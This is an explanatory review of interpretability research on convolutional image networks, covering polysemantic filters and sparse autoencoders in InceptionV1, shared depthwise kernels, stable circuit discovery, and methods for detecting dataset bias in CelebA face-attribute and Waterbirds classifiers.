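The next layer can recover all three concepts from two filters, except in the last row, where two dogs produce the same responses as a car. This rarely matters if two such dogs seldom appear in the same place. A layer with n filters can have at most n concept directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

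Polysemantic filters are a serious problem for any account that explains a network filter by filter. If a filter with five meanings connects to another filter with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter. Ablation has the same problem, because switching off filter A would damage recognition of both terriers and cars. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such filters greatly limit their approach.

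### Separating the concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the list x of all the filters' responses at one position in a layer and describes it as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list:

```
x ≈ x' = b + f1 d1 + f2 d2 + f3 d3 + ...
```

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this position, which is zero or positive. No one supplies labels. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths so as to minimise a loss, which usually has the form

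```
loss = |x − x'|² + λ (f1 |d1| + f2 |d2| + f3 |d3| + ...)
```

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original responses. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours descriptions with few and weak features, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, |d|, prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

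In the example with two filters, a car gives x = (1, 1). The autoencoder can represent this as a terrier (1, 0) plus a poodle (0, 1), with a penalty of 2λ. If it has a separate feature in the direction (1, 1), the penalty is only 1.41λ, because x has length 1.41. Both representations reproduce x perfectly, so if cars are common enough in the training images, the loss is lower with a separate car feature.

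Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as filters. The ten curve filters in mixed3b leave gaps between some orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and pointed out that "double curve" filters, which respond to two very different orientations, help fill them. Using the same kind of drawn curves, Gorton found features that closely matched the known curve filters and new ones for several of the missing orientations.

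One double curve filter split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

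Other filters split similarly. One that responded to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and another specific to fur. A second-layer filter that Olah's team couldn't classify split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey. To save computation, the autoencoders for the mixed layers covered only one branch each, and Gorton later found that many features extend over several branches. The recovered curves are good evidence that the information was present in the layer, but Gorton didn't test whether later layers use it.

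Bozoukov (2025) continued with the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many features that never respond, so Bozoukov used a variant that keeps the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. With this variant, the loss needs only the first term.

Different branches specialised in different kinds of features. In mixed4d, the branch with 1 by 1 filters contributed most to colour features. In mixed4b, features of the 5 by 5 branch responded to animals in particular poses or positions, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e were often specific to a species. To trace links, Bozoukov removed the response most closely related to a feature, found what changed most in the next layer and matched it to a feature there. In one example, features for animals facing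 left and right led to a feature for animal faces, which led to features for white dog fur and dog legs.

This example shows increasing specificity, from animals in general to dogs, but not parts combining into wholes, since dog legs come after animal faces. Bozoukov, like Gorton, offers selected cases, so we can't infer from them how common either progression is in the later layers.

### The same few kernels at every depth

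Olah and colleagues also propose that separately trained networks develop the same filters and circuits. They found curve filters in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well, but call this evidence anecdotal.

In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output map has a separate grid of weights, or kernel, for every input map. A depthwise-separable layer has only one kernel for each input map. It applies these kernels first and then mixes the results, using a single number for each pair of input and output maps:

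```
ordinary:             Y_i = sum over j of  K_ij * X_j
depthwise-separable:  Y_i = sum over j of  W_ij (K_j * X_j)
```

X_j is an input map, Y_i an output map, K a kernel, W_ij a mixing weight, and * is convolution. With 100 input maps, 100 output maps and 7 by 7 kernels, the ordinary layer needs 490,000 weights. The depthwise-separable layer needs 4,900 for the kernels and 10,000 for the mixing.

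Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million trained kernels in each of two sizes from many such networks. They trained an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number, and looked at which shapes it produced from these numbers. Ten shapes recurred, including a bright spot with a dark surround, its reverse, crosses, and patterns that are positive on one side and negative on the other. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wide one) or its derivatives, which neuroscientists use to model cells in the visual system.

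The method classified 97% of the kernels in one version of ConvNeXt V2, but only 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. The criterion was fairly loose. A kernel passed if its correlation with a reconstructed shape was above about 0.7, so the shape could leave up to half of the kernel's variation unexplained. Crosses became more common towards the end of ConvNeXt V2 and made up nearly all of the common shapes in its last layer.

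Babaiee and colleagues looked at random samples of kernels from ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet, and the kernels appeared to have no structure. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the curve circuit, because Olah's team interpreted each kernel knowing which two filters it connected.

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee et al., 2024) proposed that depthwise kernels converge on general sets that work for any dataset, task or architecture. Babaiee and colleagues repeated a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues. Yosinski's team had trained a network on ImageNet's man-made classes, moved its early layers to a new network and trained only the remaining layers on the natural classes. The new network did worse the more layers they moved, and this became standard evidence that late filters are specialised.

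With ConvNeXt, Babaiee and colleagues transferred only the depthwise kernels and froze them. Accuracy was 86.9% with or without the transfer. It was 86.2% after they shuffled the kernels across all layers, and 86.9% when they reused the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network. Kernels from a HorNet trained on food photographs worked slightly better for recognising pets than kernels a ConvNeXt had learned from pet photographs (55.5% against 52.4%).

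The comparison with the 2014 result isn't quite fair, since freezing a whole layer also freezes how it combines its inputs, while here the mixing weights could still adapt. But Babaiee and colleagues also transferred all 49 convolutional layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the new network kept 92.5% of its normal accuracy, though smaller ResNets lost considerably more. Late filters in a large modern network may therefore be less specific to their training classes than the 2014 result suggested.

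Babaiee and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then searched for the smallest adequate set of filters. They sampled 50 shapes from an autoencoder, repeatedly removed the least important one, and arrived at eight after a second round of searching. Replacing all 49,632 kernels of the largest ConvNeXt V2 with scaled and shifted copies of these eight lowered its accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. Accuracy fell to 0.09% when they used eight random kernels instead.

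They then trained networks from scratch with the eight kernels frozen, apart from an adjustable constant. A small ConvNeXt V2 reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% with ordinary training, and a HorNet reached 81.8%, compared with 82.3%. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the eight kernels with idealised versions calculated from formulas, which worked almost as well as learned kernels in a reduced ConvNeXt.

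These results rule out a hierarchy in which the kernels themselves become more complex with depth, but not one in which the complexity comes from how the layers mix their maps. In a network with eight frozen kernels, training can adjust little except the mixing weights, so any difference between an early edge filter and a late dog filter must come mainly from the mixing.

For example, a layer could detect cars using a kernel that is positive at the top and negative at the bottom. Applied to a map for windows, the kernel gives a high value where there are windows above and none below. Applied to a map for wheels, it gives a high value where there are wheels above and none below. If the layer gives the first result a mixing weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, the sum is high where windows are above and wheels are below. The output map therefore responds to cars, even though the kernel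 itself is not specific to them.

In 2024, Babaiee and colleagues froze the mixing weights and trained everything else to test whether the mixing weights are specialised. Accuracy fell even when the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same dataset, so the experiment couldn't separate specialisation from the difficulty of training around frozen weights.

### How much a circuit depends on the images

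Reading weights by hand is slow, so most later work finds circuits automatically. Researchers choose a set of images that show a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, score every filter on them and keep the highest-scoring filters. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that such circuits can change unpredictably when someone adds, removes or swaps a few equivalent images. They developed a way to keep only the stable part of a circuit and tested it on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2 Small, but not on InceptionV1.

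Their method deletes each image with a probability of 60%, runs the search on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a filter if it is confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. If τ is the required proportion and p the probability of deletion, the decision about the filter provably stays the same for up to r changes to the set of images, where

```
r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p),  rounded down
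```

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image. To cover five changes at the same τ, the method would have to delete about 89% of the images each time, which makes the search harder when there are few images. The formula gives only a guaranteed minimum. When Anani and colleagues searched again on quite different images of the same classes, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones did.

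They also measured how well each circuit recognises its class when all other filters are set to zero. On ImageNet, certified circuits in ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with about a third of the filters, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. These figures are less impressive than they look because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

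For digital watches, the stable filters responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped filters responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes spurious cues, but it removes them only from the circuit and leaves the network unchanged. If the full ResNet uses wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit is a less faithful description of how it reaches its decisions, and a search for bias should start with the dropped filters.

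## Biased face attributes in a network trained on CelebA

In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) covered the mouth on two faces or pasted a different one over it, and the network's score for "wearing lipstick" barely changed. Heat maps of the responses behind the score showed that it depended on unrelated parts of the face.

Two faces are weak evidence about a network in general, but the usual accuracy test could easily miss the problem. Test photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs. If people with lipstick nearly always wear eye make-up in both sets, a network that detects lipstick by looking at the eyes will do well on both. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a way to look for such faults without test images, by comparing the evidence a network uses for different attributes.

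### Forty attributes that overlap

The network learned from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities. For *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) had a professional labelling company mark 40 attributes as present or absent in every photograph, from "smiling" and "black hair" to "pointy nose" and "attractive". The labels apply to the whole photograph, so they don't identify the lips as the location of lipstick.

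Many of the attributes are correlated. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup", and of −0.79 between "wearing lipstick" and "male", a label that records whether people looked male to the labellers. A network could therefore predict most of the lipstick labels correctly from make-up elsewhere on the face or from another sign of gender.

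Liu and colleagues had already noticed that networks learn such overlaps. When they grouped attributes by their weights in a late layer of their network, "attractive" and "heavy makeup" fell into the same group. They presented this as a sign that the network had learned how attributes relate to each other. The later method also compares weights but treats some of the relationships as faults.

### Comparing the evidence for two attributes

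Zhang and colleagues trained an AlexNet on faces cropped from CelebA. For each attribute it gives a score, which is positive if the network judges the attribute to be present. The method first describes the score for one image as a weighted sum of the responses in one layer. This works because a ReLU either passes a value on or blocks it. For example, 3 × ReLU(x − 2) is the same as 3x − 6 whenever x is above 2. In an image where x is 5, the response has a weight of 3 and the constant is −6. In an image where x is 1, both are zero. A whole network contains a great many ReLUs, but near any one image it behaves in much the same way:

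```
Y_i ≈ v_i · x + β_i
```

Y_i is the score for attribute i, x is the list of all responses in the layer, v_i is the list of their weights, and β_i is a constant. The weights come from the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each response changes slightly. The weights are valid only for that image and small changes to it.

Most responses hardly affect a given attribute, so the second step removes them with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights. The method looks for the mask that minimises

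```
average of (approximate score − actual score)²  +  λ × (number of responses kept)
```

over the training images. A larger λ keeps fewer responses. Each attribute has a single mask for all images, which picks out the places that generally matter to it.

The third step measures how similar the remaining weights of two attributes are:

```
cosine = (v_i · v_j) / (|v_i| |v_j|)
```

The cosine is 1 if both scores depend on the same responses in the same proportions, 0 if they depend on entirely different ones, and −1 if everything that raises one score lowers the other. Suppose a layer has only three responses, one each for the mouth, the eyes and the hair. If the weights are (1, 1, 0) for "smiling" and (0, 1, 1) for "black hair", the product v_i · v_j is 1 and each list has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2. People would expect 0, because a smile has nothing to do with hair colour. The cosine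 is higher because both scores use the eye response, which the network might have learned to do because smiling people and people with black hair often had similar eyes in the training photographs.

To find such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues recorded how they expected the attributes to be related in 597 of the 780 possible pairs. They labelled 549 pairs as not related, 18 as probably positively related, 21 as probably negatively related and 9 as definitely negatively related, such as black hair and blond hair. For each label, they calculated the mean and spread of the network's cosines for all the pairs with that label, and used a bell curve with this mean and spread as the expected distribution.

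The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare this curve with the distribution of a pair's actual cosines across all training images that show at least one of the two attributes. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d, it equals d²/(2s²). With s = 0.25, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.08 and a difference of 0.5 gives 2. An attribute's bias score is the average over all its labelled pairs, so one mistaken label has little effect on it.

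### Blind spots and failure modes

A pair with a high KL divergence can conflict with expectations in two ways. In both, the pair's average cosine differs from the expected value by more than 0.2. If the average lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the pair is a blind spot, meaning the network treats the two attributes as more or less unrelated although people expect a relationship. For example, a pair with an average of 0.1 and an expected value of 0.4 is a blind spot.

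If the average is above 0.2 or below −0.2, the network has linked the attributes in a way that people don't expect, and the method uses the pair to derive a failure mode, a combination of attributes on which the network is likely to make mistakes. "Smiling" and "black hair", with 0.5 instead of 0, would be such a pair. The network should then have trouble with faces with only one of the two attributes. The failure mode is whichever of these two combinations has fewer training images, for instance smiling people without black hair.

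In the CelebA network, Zhang and colleagues found five blind spots. The network had not linked "attractive" to earrings, necklaces or neckties, and it had not learned that "chubby" tends to exclude "oval face" or that "wearing hat" tends to exclude "bangs".

Some of these may have simpler causes than a fault in what the network learned. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that two people who independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images disagreed about "oval face" on 466 of them, nearly as often as if they had tossed coins. If the labels supplied with CelebA are similarly unreliable, a network has little chance of learning what an oval face excludes. When Wu and colleagues checked the supplied labels against cropped faces, 56% of the "wearing necklace" labels and 30% of the "wearing necktie" labels were wrong, perhaps because the labelling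 company had seen the whole photograph. Zhang and colleagues also gave their network only cropped faces, so the necklace or tie may often have been outside the image.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second AlexNet on 24 attributes from the SUN Attribute database, which has 14,000 photographs of scenes. Its largest blind spot was that it had not learned to treat "foliage" and "man-made" as opposites. They explain that vegetation and man-made things appear together in many training images, and call this a typical dataset bias. But trees and buildings also appear together on most real streets, so the network may be right not to treat the two attributes as opposites.

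### Low error rates for the wrong reasons

In the first of three experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the bias scores with error rates. The CelebA network had an error rate of 8.1% for lipstick and 4.5% for double chins, both below its average of 11.1% for all attributes. Yet both were among the four attributes with the highest bias scores.

*Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) reports that only 4.7% of CelebA images are labelled as having a double chin, so a network that always answered "no" would nearly match the low error rate for that attribute. The paper's ResNet-50, trained on the same 40 attributes, missed 48% of double chins in frontal faces but wrongly reported one in only 1.4% of the other faces.

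Zhang, Bieri and Günther also drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by its effect on the network's score and adds the maps up. When the network predicted that a rare attribute was absent, the heat map often showed nothing or highlighted a corner of the picture. They conclude that the network made these predictions almost by default, without using the face. A version they trained with more weight on errors for the rarer answer missed only 6% of double chins but falsely detected double chins in 14% of other faces.

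Lipstick is a better example of accuracy that hides a bias. It appears in 47% of the images, so a network needs real evidence to reach an error of 8.1%. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, found a similar problem in ResNet-50 networks trained on about 21,000 CelebA images. They scaled each heat map so that its values add up to 1 and measured the overlap of two maps, A and B, as

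```
overlap = sum of (A × B)  /  sum of ((A + B) / 2)²
```

The sums run over all positions, and the result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. The heat map for lipstick had an overlap of 0.94 with the one for "male", the highest of any attribute. The lipstick map covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth.

However, a network can use the same part of the face for two attributes without using the same feature. "Eyeglasses" also overlapped strongly with "male" (0.86), although the network's predictions for the two were only weakly correlated. Serianni and colleagues trained networks to recognise "male" using only photographs of people with glasses. These networks relied mainly on the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid the features they would otherwise have used around the eyes. The original networks had probably used different features there for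 glasses and for gender. This may also explain part of the overlap for lipstick, but a network that had learned what lipstick looks like would not need hair and eyebrows to detect it.

### How bias in the data becomes bias in the network

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues biased the datasets on purpose. They picked ten random pairs of attributes from each dataset and, for each pair, removed a share τ of the images that had only one of the two attributes. If there were 1,000 such images, τ = 0.75 would leave 250. With τ = 1, none remain, and each attribute predicts the other perfectly. They used four levels of τ for CelebA and three for SUN, and trained a new network for each pair at each level, 70 in total.

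The KL divergence usually fell as the data was made less biased, so it responds to dataset bias, but not proportionally. A small bias in the data produced a large bias in the network for "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose", but had little effect for "male" and "oval face".

One weakness of the experiment is that removing images also shrinks the training set. If two unrelated attributes each appear in half of the images, setting τ = 1 removes half of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that removed the same number of images at random, so part of the change may come from the smaller training sets.

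Later experiments with artificial biases suggest why some pairs are more sensitive than others. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) turned some images into photographic negatives, more often in one class than in the other. If the two classes are equally large, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second are negatives, then 30% of all negatives belong to the first class. A network that assigns only 25% of the negatives to that class has amplified the bias. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the data were unbiased, and none or even a reduction when the bias was total. Between these extremes, the networks consistently amplified the bias. This happened mainly when negatives were easier to recognise than the classes.

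*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even when the square predicted the label better.

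This could explain the result for make-up and noses, but not the one for gender and oval faces. Heavy make-up covers much of the face, while a pointed nose is small and hard to judge. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about pointed noses on 490 of 1,000 images, so a network might well use make-up as a cue if the data allow it. Oval faces are almost as hard to judge, and "male" is among the easiest labels, with only 23 disagreements, so the same reasoning wrongly predicts that the network would use gender as a cue for oval faces. Zhang and colleagues say that it was easy for the network to find correct patterns for both attributes. This is surprising for oval faces, since the ResNet-50 that Zhang, Bieri and Günther studied missed 60% of them.

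Serianni and colleagues ran a similar test that kept the number of training images constant. They varied the correlation between "male" and either "wavy hair" or "blond hair" from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation weakened, the heat map for wavy hair overlapped less with the one for "male". For blond hair, the overlap didn't change. They suspect that something without a label in CelebA connects blond hair with gender. If so, balancing the labels would not remove this bias. Yet many methods for reducing bias balance labels and use blond hair in CelebA as their standard test.

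### Predicting the network's mistakes

The best evidence that the method finds real faults comes from the third experiment, where it predicts errors on new images. For each failure mode, Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately the network recognised the two attributes in test images with the predicted combination. They compared this with its accuracy on all test images that matched the combination in one attribute, whatever the other was.

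They also tried a simpler method that uses only label counts. For each pair of attributes, it takes the rarest combination of labels as the failure mode. It then ranks the pairs by entropy, a measure of how evenly the training images are spread over the combinations. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the failure modes at the top of each list.

| Failure modes | Method | Ordinary images | Predicted combinations | Drop in points |
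|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | Cosines | 73.81 | 40.22 | 33.59 |
| | Label counts | 74.10 | 60.37 | 13.73 |
| CelebA, top 25 | Cosines | 67.06 | 49.23 | 17.83 |
| | Label counts | 68.24 | 59.79 | 8.45 |
| SUN, top 40 | Cosines | 68.65 | 38.98 | 29.68 |
| | Label counts | 63.36 | 35.89 | 27.47 |
| SUN, top 50 | Cosines | 65.73 | 38.86 | 26.87 |
| | Label counts | 59.29 | 35.62 | 23.67 |

On the top five combinations from CelebA, the network was wrong more often than right. Both methods choose rare combinations, which are difficult for any network, so rarity alone is unlikely to account for a 20-point difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that counts can't show which regularities a network will learn. Suppose 90% of people with lipstick wear earrings, while people without lipstick are evenly divided. A network that learns what lipstick wearers have in common will probably link lipstick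 with earrings, but one that learns what the other faces have in common may not.

The comparison would be more convincing with a stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues write that the baseline selected the attribute pairs with the highest entropy. Entropy is highest when all combinations are about equally common, so this would put the least lopsided pairs first, which is an odd way to look for bias. Their own method also benefited from 597 human judgements about which attributes belong together.

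On the SUN scenes, the advantage was only 2 to 3 points, and the combinations chosen by label counts had the lower accuracy. The long lists may partly explain this, since the advantage on CelebA also halved between the top 5 and the top 25. Zhang and colleagues labelled only 146 relationships for SUN, so a good ranking makes much less difference in a list of 40.

### Doubts about the standard

Zhang and colleagues based the diagnosis on the responses in AlexNet's first layer. Its feature maps have the highest resolution, so they show most precisely which part of the face matters. The edges of black hair, for example, should be in a different place from the edges of a smile. But first-layer filters respond to little more than edges and colours. The same edge along the upper lip could help a network to recognise a smile, a moustache or lipstick, so a high cosine doesn't prove that two attributes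 share a concept. The diagnosis seems less likely to miss a concept that they do share. If both scores depend on the same filter in a later layer, the gradient passes back through that filter to the same edges, and the overlap should still be visible. Repeating the diagnosis in a later layer would show how many of the conflicts depend on the choice of layer.

A more basic problem is that the expected values come from the network being tested. If the network's representations of nearly every attribute included signs of gender, the cosines of unrelated pairs might average 0.3. The method would then use 0.3 as the expected value and would not flag most of these pairs. It would even report a blind spot for a pair that the network had correctly learned as unrelated, with a cosine of 0, because 0 is more than 0.2 below 0.3. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network has learned most pairs well,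 so the method can find only the exceptions. Setting the expected value for unrelated pairs to zero would avoid this problem. The definitely negative pairs have no such obvious value, and because there are only nine of them, one badly learned pair could shift their average noticeably.

The labelled relationships depend on the common sense of whoever supplies them. Zhang and colleagues give the link between heavy make-up and being attractive as an example of ground truth. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about "attractive" on 377 of 1,000 images, and Park and He treat the label as a social judgement, not a fact about the face. Park and He sorted images by which group of attributes fitted best and estimated how likely the images in each group were to be labelled attractive. For women, the estimate was 75% in a group that combined youth, make-up and smiling, and 6% in one that combined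 signs of ageing, facial hair and a heavier build. For men, the estimates were 28% and 10%. The 6% is less certain than the other figures because few women fell into the second group.

A network that tied attractiveness to make-up would pass the test despite reproducing this double standard, while the real network failed because it ignored earrings. The method can therefore show where a network departs from people's expectations, but it can't detect a prejudice that those people share.

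Zhang and colleagues accept that some relationships have no clear answer. Neckties and moustaches are on different parts of the body, but both are much more common in men. Users can label the pair as unrelated if they consider a moustache poor evidence for a tie, label it as positive if they consider it reasonable evidence, or leave it out if they are unsure. This makes the method adaptable, but two careful people could report different biases in the same network. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), need no labelled relationships.

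## Finding a bias that nobody has labelled

To diagnose the CelebA network, Zhang and colleagues needed a list of 40 attributes and people's judgements about how those attributes should be related. This approach can't find a cue that isn't on the list, and someone who receives a finished network may have no list. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues look for spurious cues using only the network and a set of images with ordinary class labels. Their method splits one layer's responses into concepts, then uses the network's mistakes to decide which concepts are suspicious.

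### Splitting a layer's responses into concepts

The splitting step comes from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). To explain a class, CRAFT takes all the images that the network assigned to that class, including those it misclassified, because leaving out mistakes could hide important biases. It cuts these images into patches, enlarges each patch to full size, runs it through the network and averages each feature map into a single number. This gives each patch a list of responses, one per filter, none of them negative because the layer ends with a ReLU.

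Non-negative matrix factorization looks for a few concept directions that can rebuild all these lists by addition:

```
A ≈ U Wᵀ     (no negative numbers in U or W)
```

Each row of A holds the responses to one patch, each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one patch. The method chooses U and W to minimize the squared error.

Suppose a layer has three filters, which respond to blue areas, feathers and fine lines. If the concept "water" is (2, 0, 1) and the concept "plumage" is (0, 3, 1), then a patch with responses (4, 3, 3) contains two units of water and one of plumage. The method can only add concepts, so it can't describe a patch as a lot of water minus some sky. As a result, its concepts tend to match things visible in the patches. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no concept labels, but it uses far fewer concepts, about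 ten per class in the experiments on birds and faces.

Fel and colleagues give an example of a cue that few people would have thought to test. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

### What one gradient step adds or removes

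Vitry and colleagues' clearest test uses Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the training images, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the test images, it matches only half the time, so a network that has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds will make many mistakes.

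For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network classifies as a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird. Since a false negative shows a waterbird's body, Vitry and colleagues reason that the missing evidence is more likely to be the water. A false positive shows a landbird's body, so water in the image probably caused the error.

To find out which concepts would correct each mistake, they calculate the gradient of the loss and take one step that reduces the error. Training would use such a step to adjust the weights, but here it adjusts the layer's responses, a:

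```
a' = a − d × gradient
```

Here d is the size of the step. They set any negative values in a' to zero, describe a and a' with the same concepts, and count a concept as present if its strength is above zero. The bias score of a concept is

```
score = ½ × (share of false negatives where the step adds it
             + share of false positives where the step removes it)
```

Changes in the opposite direction reduce each share. Suppose the step adds "open water" in 70 of 100 false negatives and removes it in 30 of 50 false positives, and never does the opposite. The score is (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65, above the 0.55 threshold for treating a concept as a bias. If the step also removed the concept in the other 30 false negatives, the first share would fall to 0.40 and the score to 0.50, below the threshold.

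The score depends heavily on the assumption about which features are missing from the misclassified images. The bird network computes its two class scores from this layer using only averaging and one weighted sum, so the gradient points along the same line for every mistake and varies only in sign and size. The step adds whatever the final weights count as evidence for a waterbird, whether water or webbed feet. The score distinguishes the two only if the network has already detected the feet in most of the false negatives. If many of the misclassified waterbirds are half hidden in reeds, the step may add webbed feet as often as water, and the method will flag a legitimate feature.

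### Good results on birds, weaker ones on faces

In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, the factorization reliably produced a concept whose strongest patches were mostly background. This is only modest evidence of bias, since many small patches of a bird photograph contain nothing but background. The scores are more informative, because the strongest patches of concepts that scored above 0.55 were more than 80% background on average, while a concept for the birds themselves changed much less under the gradient step. An image-labelling program suggested "bamboo" for the patches of a landbird concept and "wave" and "blue whale" for those of a waterbird concept.

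To test whether the network uses these concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted every concept with a score above 0.55 from the layer's responses. They rescaled what was left to its original size and had the network classify it, without changing any weights. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The table shows percentages averaged over ten networks, with standard errors for the last column. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of class and spurious attribute where it is lowest, such as waterbirds on land.

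| | Overall | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 82.1 | 69.1 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Flagged concepts removed | 86.4 | 77.6 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8 | 66.8 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, unchanged | 95.3 | 81.3 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| Flagged concepts removed | 94.9 | 86.4 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Random concepts removed | 94.1 | 79.3 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, while random removal didn't help. This is good evidence that the network used the background concepts. But it still misclassified more than a third of the worst group, so it either relied on the background in ways that the flagged concepts didn't cover or had learned too little about the birds. Methods that retrain a network using background labels reach 87% to 93%, although with a larger network.

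On CelebA, the task was to tell blond from non-blond people, with gender as the known spurious cue. Vitry and colleagues reused the settings from Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10.4 points. The control is much less convincing here, because the results of random removal varied so much that it could easily work as well on average as removing the flagged concepts. The worst group is probably blond men, and the test set has only 180 of them, so the gain would amount to about 19 pictures.

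A simpler possible explanation for the gain is that removing the flagged concepts made the network answer "blond" more readily for everyone. Most of the flagged concepts that Vitry and colleagues illustrate counted as evidence for "not blond". One showed only dark hair, which is a poor example of a spurious cue because it is a large part of what "not blond" means. Answering "blond" more readily would help blond men, raise accuracy for the rarer class and slightly lower overall accuracy, which is the pattern in the table. One could test this by lowering the score that the network requires for "blond" and checking whether worst-group accuracy rises just as much.

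The flagged concepts correlated only weakly with the gender label, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and none exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds, the corresponding correlations with the background were 0.39 and 0.15. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so no single type of patch can capture it, and that the method finds partial signs of it, such as long hair, lips and eye make-up.

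If they are right, "long hair" may describe what the network learned better than "gender" does. A network learning hair colour has no access to the gender label, only to pixels that go with it. This would also fit Serianni and colleagues' suspicion that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with gender. But because the match is weak, nobody can check the explanation against the existing labels. The rise in accuracy doesn't confirm the name of any single concept either, because the experiment removed all the flagged concepts together. One could test "long hair" by removing that concept alone and seeing whether the answers change mainly for people with long hair.

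The method also had trouble with coloured handwritten digits, where each digit usually appeared in its own colour. It found the colour concepts in a small non-convolutional network, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the images used for the search. Vitry and colleagues think colour and shape were entangled in the same directions. When they trained networks on digits without a colour bias, the method still flagged one or two concepts per network on average, and removing those also harmed the networks. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept, but it doesn't prove that there is a bias.

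Part of the problem may be that Vitry and colleagues examined only the last layer before the class scores. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts of the same class tend to merge in late layers, because the network has to bring all images of a class together there. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of patches where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorization in an earlier layer. In one example, this split a concept for the class "parachute" into several narrower ones. Vitry and colleagues leave this step to future work, so their method can identify water as evidence for a waterbird but can't show which earlier filters detect the water, or whether the network had already combined the bird with its background several layers before the last one.

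### Looking for the bias in the photographs

A method that relies on a network's mistakes to find a bias needs images that the network gets wrong. If every waterbird in the available images is on water and every landbird on land, a network that relies on the background may make too few mistakes for the bias score to be useful. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) avoids this problem by examining the training images instead of the classifier.

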